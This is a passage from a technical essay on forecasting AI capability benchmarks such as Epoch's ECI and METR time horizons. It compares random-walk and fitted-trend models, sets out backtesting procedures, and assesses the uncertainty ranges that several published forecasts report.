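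Epoch's published interval did better than the textbook range for the line. Its 90% interval for 9 November runs from about 164.4 to 173.9, which puts the rounded score of 174 at its upper edge. The textbook 90% range is 165.4 to 170.4. Both use the same straight line, but Epoch's also allows for errors in the index itself. A pure random walk has a 90% upper limit of 174.7, not much higher than Epoch's. The outcome therefore shows that the textbook range was too narrow, but not that a unit root was the reason.

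The slope may also have changed, but even with the drift from October 2025 to April 2026, 21.1 points a year, the random walk would have predicted only 171.3.

The choice of date also affects the result, since this check uses 9 November only because a strong model came out that day. A day earlier, the record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, about one point above the fitted line.

### Checking the version of the index

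The forecast and the outcome also need to be on the same scale. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but by the time Epoch announced the record of 174, it listed Astra at 169. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* appeared at about the start of September, when the fitted line was at 165.3. That forecast was less than a point too low for the earlier score but almost four points too low for the later one, which is outside the forecast's 95% range.

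Older models' scores had changed as well. In June, the news site ProPakistani reported Epoch's scores for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro as 161 and 160. By September they were 162.48 and 161.71. A random-walk forecast actually made in June would therefore have started about 1.5 points lower than the one above.

The change to Astra's score may come from new results that Epoch added for that model, in which case it is little evidence about Fable 5.2. Epoch may also have re-estimated the whole index, perhaps with the Bayesian method that Barry describes. Near-perfect scores make the newest models harder to place. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

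If the whole index shifted up by three points near the frontier, Fable 5.2's score of 174 would be 171 on the September scale. If the change instead stretched distances from GPT-5's score of 150 proportionally, Fable 5.2 would be at 170.2. The table compares the probability each forecast gave to these outcomes.

| Fable 5.2 on the September scale | Standard errors above the line | Standard errors above the random walk | Odds for the pure random walk over the line |
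|---|---|---|---|
| 174 (no revision) | 4.3 | 1.6 | 48 to 1 |
| 171 (shift) | 2.2 | 0.7 | 3 to 1 |
| 170.2 (stretch) | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 to 1 |

A three-point revision is enough to turn strong evidence into very weak evidence. The first 13 records favoured independent errors over a pure random walk by about 3 to 1, so an outcome of 171 would roughly cancel that evidence.

A forecaster can resolve this by downloading the November version of the whole index, refitting both models to the records up to June, and comparing their forecasts with Fable 5.2's score in the same file. This tests the models fairly, although the revised scores contain information that nobody had in June. Judging what a forecaster could have known also requires data saved on the day of the forecast.

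### From a level to an arrival date

People often want to know when AI will reach some level, but choosing a meaningful threshold is a separate problem, because high ECI scores don't translate directly into usefulness at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch's standard for employees.

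Take a threshold 20 points above Claude Fable 5, at 182.5, which is the same distance as from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. For a random walk in continuous time with known drift $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$, the time to first reach a level $d$ points away follows an inverse Gaussian distribution, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{d}{\mu}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{d\sigma^2}{\mu^3}$$

After the expected wait of $d/\mu$ years, accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{d/\mu}$ points. Dividing by the speed, $\mu$, converts this to years, and squaring gives the variance of the wait, $\sigma^2 d/\mu^3$.

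With a drift of 14.86 and a volatility of 4.6, the mean wait is 1.35 years, or 16 months, from June 2026. Its variance is $20 \times 4.6^2/14.86^3$, or 0.129, so the standard deviation is about 4.3 months. The distribution has a longer tail on the late side, and its 95% range is 9 to 26 months.

This range is too narrow because it treats the drift as known. The drift's standard error is 3.5 points a year, and an error of that size changes the expected wait by about

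$$\frac{d}{\mu^2} \times 3.5 = 0.32 \text{ years}$$

or nearly four months. Combining both sources gives a standard deviation of 5.7 months, but this approximation hides how lopsided the distribution has become. If the true drift is 7 points a year, the expected wait is almost three years. If it is 23, the wait is just over ten months.

A better range comes from turning the level forecast on its side. Draw a horizontal line at 182.5 and find the dates at which it crosses the upper and lower limits of the forecast range. For the pure random walk, this means solving

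$$\hat\mu h - d = \pm 2.20\,\sigma\sqrt{h + \frac{h^2}{T}}$$

for $h$. The solutions are 0.68 and 3.62 years, so the 95% range is 8 to 43 months. (It is slightly late, because a random walk can pass the threshold and then fall back, whereas a record would still stand.) Uncertainty about the drift barely changes the early limit but moves the late one by almost a year and a half.

The same method works for the other models:

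| Method | Central date for ECI 182.5 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line | November 2027 | August 2027 – March 2028 |
| Random walk plus noise | October 2027 | May 2027 – June 2028 |
| Pure random walk | October 2027 | February 2027 – January 2030 |

The median is a safer summary of arrival dates than the mean. If the drift could be zero or negative, the threshold might never be reached, and even a small chance of that makes the mean wait infinite. The forecast range has a latest date only when the drift is clearly above zero at the chosen confidence level. The ECI's drift is 4.3 standard errors from zero, which is enough to give a 95% range a latest date, but not a 99.9% range.

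New records change these dates by different amounts. If we take the score of 174 at face value and keep the June estimate of the drift, the pure random walk has 8.5 points to go from 9 November, and its central date moves from October 2027 to June 2027. A forecaster who trusts the original trend line and expects scores to return to it would keep the date of November 2027.

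## Backtesting rival models and judging published forecasts

Claude Fable 5.2's record provides only one test of the rival forecasts, and the result depends on how Epoch revised the index. A backtest repeats the comparison from many past dates. At each date, the forecaster hides all later scores, fits every candidate model to the rest, and compares the forecasts with the hidden scores.

### Running a backtest

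1. Download one version of the series and use it throughout, so that revisions don't count as forecast errors.
2. List the candidate models before seeing how they score. Always include a random walk with drift, because it is simple and represents the possibility that a fitted line rules out.
3. Fix the forecast lengths in advance. At least one should be close to the distance at which people will use the forecast.
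4. Fit each model to the first few records and forecast. Then add the next record, refit and forecast again. This is called an expanding window. Anything else the model needs, such as a break date, must also come from the earlier data alone.
5. Score the central forecasts by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss. Score the ranges separately.
6. Compare the models date by date, allowing for forecasts that cover some of the same months.

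Counting how often a range contains the outcome is not enough, because a very wide range nearly always does. The interval score also charges for width. For a 90% range from $l$ to $u$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$(u-l) + 20 \times \text{(distance of } y \text{ outside the range)}$$

and lower is better. Moving one end out by a point costs one point of width. It saves 20 points times the chance that the outcome lies beyond that end, so widening pays until that chance falls to 5%.

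The next table shows the results of applying the procedure to the 13 ECI records, starting once five are available. The longer forecasts are for the last record set within six months, if it came at least 140 days later. Errors are in ECI points, and a positive error means the actual score was above the forecast.

| Forecast made after | Line, next record | Random walk, next record | Line, 5–6 months | Random walk, 5–6 months |
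|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | −0.5 | +0.2 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 | −2.3 | −2.2 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 0.0 | +1.3 | +1.8 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.2 | +1.1 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.0 | −1.1 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | +1.3 | +1.3 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | +2.3 | +1.2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | +0.7 | −1.2 | – | – |
| RMSE | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The two models are about equally accurate. For the next record, the line's squared error is larger by 0.16 on average, with a standard error of 0.63. The line did better after GPT-5 Pro's low score, which turned out not to last. The random walk did better in spring 2026, when scores kept running ahead of the old trend. (Both models had the advantage of knowing when the next record would arrive.)

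Their ranges differ much more. For the next record, the line's 90% ranges averaged 5.7 points wide and contained seven of eight outcomes, with the eighth just outside. The random walk's averaged 8.0 points and contained all eight. At five to six months, the line's ranges averaged 7.4 points and contained four of five outcomes, while the random walk's averaged 19.1 points and contained all five. The line therefore has the better interval score at both distances, 5.8 against 8.0 for the next record and 7.9 against 19.1 at five to six months.

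Eight forecasts are too few to confirm that their ranges are reliable. Ranges that cover only 70% of outcomes would still contain at least seven of eight independent outcomes about a quarter of the time.

The longer forecasts provide even less evidence than their number suggests. All five fall between June 2025 and June 2026, a span that contains only two non-overlapping six-month periods. In a random walk, two six-month forecasts made 23 days apart share most of their future shocks, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.87. For monthly forecasts six months ahead, errors $j$ months apart have a correlation of $1-j/6$ for $j$ up to 6. If the errors are normally distributed, their squares have a correlation of $(1-j/6)^2$. Summing these correlations shows that an average squared error from 60 such forecasts is only about as precise as one from 15 independent forecasts.

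One more outcome can reverse the ranking. When forecasting Fable 5.2's score of 174 from the June data, the line gets an interval score of 77 and the random walk gets 12. Adding this forecast to the five longer ones changes the averages to 19.3 for the line and 17.9 for the random walk. But if three points of the 174 came from a revision to the index, the line's average is 9.3, well below the random walk's. This backtest therefore doesn't show which model has the better ranges, but it does show that the random walk's were wider than necessary for most of the past year.

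### Epoch's test of eight curves

The April 2026 study in which Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures was an expanding-window backtest. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure by ordinary least squares, with $t$ in years and the time horizon in logarithms:

| Curve | Formula or description |
|---|---|
| Global line | $a+bt$ |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
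| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined at a break, whichever has the lower BIC |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ |
| Hyperbola | $a+b/(t_0-t)$, which becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

The first forecasts used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch then added one observation at a time. At each step it measured the RMSE for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose in advance to use six months as the main test, a compromise between forecasting far enough ahead to be useful and having only a short history to test on.

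The reasoning split did best across the three measures that sped up. Several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, the global line predicted best.

To check how stable these rankings were, Epoch compared the curves again after removing single observations or, for the daily series, a continuous tenth of the data. It kept a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch describes this as an approximate check rather than a formal test, and the method does not correct for the months that overlapping forecasts share.

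All eight candidates are fixed functions of time, so the study is no evidence on whether a random walk would have predicted better. This affects how to read the acceleration. Suppose that 13 evenly spaced records lie on a line, except that the last is five points higher because of a lasting improvement. A refitted line raises its next forecast by only 1.5 points and is 3.5 too low. A random walk starts from the new level and is only 0.4 too high. An upward-bending curve can also absorb part of the jump, so it might beat the global line even if the underlying pace never changed. (If the five points were a measurement error, the line would be 1.5 too high and the random walk 5.4.)

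The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. Epoch's ECI test begins three months before o1-mini came out, when nobody could have fitted a separate line for reasoning models. The study is good evidence that one global line described the past few years poorly on three measures, but weaker evidence that someone forecasting in 2024 would have picked the winning curve. Epoch also scored only central forecasts, so it did not test whether any of the curves would have had reliable error ranges.

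### Four trajectories through METR's data

A 2026 forum post, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, compared four curves for how ability changes over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. For each curve, it fitted everything together in a Bayesian model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, whereas METR estimates the horizons first and then fits a trend.

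The post compared the four using ELPD-LOO, which estimates how much probability a model would give to each result if that result were left out of the fit. It adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, or about 3 after the author added METR's older data, which are small gaps for a total over all the task results. The forecasts were much further apart. These are the average dates for reaching two time horizons at 50% success, with 95% ranges:

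| Path of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |

The S-curve almost never reached either threshold. For a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from the initial assumption.

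ELPD-LOO scores the prediction of each result from all the others, including results from later models, so it does not test forecasting. Four curves can predict a missing point equally well and still differ in how well they extrapolate. An expanding window would test extrapolation directly, but for now only over short periods compared with a forecast for 2032. The curves are also all smooth functions of time, so even their combined spread does not account for a trend that wanders randomly.

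The post's other main claim, that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, has not held up as well. The author reasoned that METR had used tasks of typical difficulty instead of averaging over easy and hard ones. METR researchers replied in the comments that fitting a curve to results from all tasks already includes much of that variation, and the author accepted that the description of METR's method was wrong. A METR statistician's Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. The post also treated the human completion times as exact, and its author warned that this made all the ranges too narrow.

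The dispute matters less for the 50% forecasts because the two definitions agree there. For a one-month horizon at 80% success, switching from typical tasks to the average over all tasks delays the post's forecast dates by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve.

### Forecasting through an intermediate score

In *Forecasting frontier language model agent capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six ways of predicting benchmark scores, each starting from either release date or training compute. Two predicted the benchmark score directly with an S-curve. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, either Elo or PC-1, with a straight line, then converted that to a benchmark score with an S-curve. Elo is a rating based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation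 between models.

They split 38 AI models into four groups by date, and used the earlier groups to predict each later one. These are the average errors for frontier models on six benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Intermediate measure | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

In a separate test of PC-1, the researchers calculated it only from data available at the time and left out the benchmark they were predicting. This is good practice, because otherwise the answer can leak into the forecast. However, none of the six methods was a random walk, and some test periods lasted only two months. They acknowledged that they had little evidence about longer forecasts. Percentage errors also shrink near 0% and 100%, so an average across benchmarks partly reflects how close the scores on each one were to those limits.

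They then used release date and Elo, the second-best route, to forecast harder tests. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they expected AI agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. This range, which they got by resampling the data 10,000 times, covers only the uncertainty in the fitted curves, not the possibility that a later development changes the trend.

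Ho and colleagues extrapolated frontier capability in the original units of the scale behind the ECI. Capability had risen by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67). They extended this trend three years, to October 2028, and got a score of about 4.4. They then converted that score to a time horizon of 17 weeks (range 2.6 to 30 weeks), using a fitted relationship in which the horizon is proportional to $e^{3.69C}$, where $C$ is capability.

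The range appears to reflect uncertainty in the slope alone. Three years at 0.67 units a year rather than 0.45 adds 0.66 units, which corresponds to a factor of $e^{3.69\times0.66} \approx 11.4$, and the top of the published range is 11.5 times the bottom. The range therefore makes almost no allowance for future shocks or for errors in the conversion to time horizons, which had an R² of 0.85.

Their backtest had one starting point, September 2024, and the extrapolated line slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They chose that date as a hard case because reasoning models were about to arrive. They also simulated data to see how quickly they could detect a doubling of the pace. With moderate noise it took two to three months, but in simulations with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The underlying trend in those simulations was a straight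 line, so a random walk would probably cause even more false alarms.

### What the published ranges leave out

Kwa and colleagues give the fullest account of their range. For the date of a one-month time horizon, they changed one thing at a time: the sample of tasks, the attempts, the AI models in the fit, the weighting and other settings, and the human completion times. Each change produced a distribution of dates. They put the central estimate in mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. (Their discussion gives mid-2028 to mid-2030, while their introduction extends the range to mid-2031.)

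The researchers state that their analysis excludes future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, which are "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". They therefore did not intend the two-year range to be used as a full forecast.

| Forecast | The range covers | The range omits |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, one-month horizon | Tasks, attempts, choice of AI models, some settings | Changes in the trend, accumulated shocks, differences from real work |
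| Epoch's interval for the next ECI record | Errors in the index, constant scatter around the line | Accumulated shocks, a change in slope |
| Ho and colleagues, October 2028 | The slope | Conversion to time horizons, scatter, future shocks |
| Pimpale and colleagues, benchmark dates | Errors in the fitted curves, through resampling | New training methods, future shocks |
| The forum reanalysis | Task difficulty, the settings of each curve | Errors in human times, the choice between curves, a wandering trend |

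Even the part of an interval that covers measurement error can be incomplete. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) said that its intervals for individual models account for the choice of tasks but not for errors in the estimated task lengths. About 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be too long, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might shorten the leading models' horizons by about 30%, although anything from 0 to 60% was possible. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 30% reduction equals about two months of progress. The error would affect the newest models most, and could make the trend look steeper than it is.

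### METR's case for the exponential trend

Kwa and colleagues argue that errors in individual horizons matter much less than errors in the slope. In their example, halving every horizon delays the date when horizons reach one month by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. The slope changed little when they altered the weighting, the regression method or the settings of the success curves. Horizons doubled every 204 days at 80% success and every 207 days at 50%. Success rates also rose at similar speeds on tidy and messy tasks.

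Kwa and colleagues also tested their trend on data from outside the original period. Their early work covered only models from 2023 and 2024, and suggested a doubling time of about six months with very wide error bars. They then wrote 66 short tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The trend from 2023 to 2025, extended backwards, agreed with the older models' results within the margin of error. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems, growth was also roughly exponential, but the doubling time was only about 70 days. They think inaccurate time estimates for the easiest problems explain part of the difference.

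Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted the horizon poorly, while an exponential had an R² of at least 0.96. The 12 frontier models were considered too few to justify more parameters. That is a reasonable argument for a simple curve, but a high R² does not show that deviations from the trend fade over time, and having too little data to fit a more complicated curve is not evidence against one.

In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) defended the long-run slope, arguing that the horizons span such a large range that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's was half a second or three seconds. But METR also reported a colleague's concern that systematic errors in the lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. METR reports that only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more in the expanded test suite had measured human times.

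The note also contains a rough test of the forecast. Time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, while a 207-day doubling time implies growth of about 2.5-fold, so measured growth exceeded the forecast by 1.3 doublings. Much of that gap could be measurement error, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model then, extended 1.4 doublings below its estimate.

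The robustness checks are good evidence that time horizons grew roughly exponentially and that no single measurement choice produced the trend. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the horizons with different success curves and did not dispute the exponential growth. But they scored predictions of success on held-out tasks and did not use release dates in the fit. Even if their method estimates each model's horizon better, it doesn't show how far the horizons of later models might stray from the trend line.

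### Questions to ask about an extrapolation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking calibration. Readers therefore have to judge most extrapolations by their methods. Costa proposes checking the measurements before fitting any trend, including whether different versions of a test are properly linked and whether the results come from independent sources. The following questions apply similar checks to the whole forecast.

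1. Do all the scores come from one version of the measure? A three-point revision to the ECI would remove most of the evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 provided for a random walk.
2. How many actual releases are in the data? Daily values filled in between records add no new tests.
3. Why does the series start and end where it does? METR's estimated doubling time more than halves when the start moves from 2019 to 2024.
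4. If there is a break, did its date come from a known event or from a search? A search can easily find one in a random walk with constant drift.
5. What happens to the range if misses last? If the ECI is a pure random walk, the range for its yearly pace is more than five times as wide as the textbook one.
6. Which errors does the range include? Ho and colleagues' forecast for 2028 has a wide range, but uncertainty in the slope accounts for nearly all of it.
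7. Did the authors test the method at the distance they are forecasting, and against a random walk? Pimpale and colleagues had test periods as short as two months for forecasts of a year or more.
8. How many of those tests were independent? The five longer ECI forecasts above cover only two separate six-month periods.
9. If the forecast relies on training compute, how many models have known values for both compute and capability? Only 7 of the 62 in Costa's audit had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate at all.
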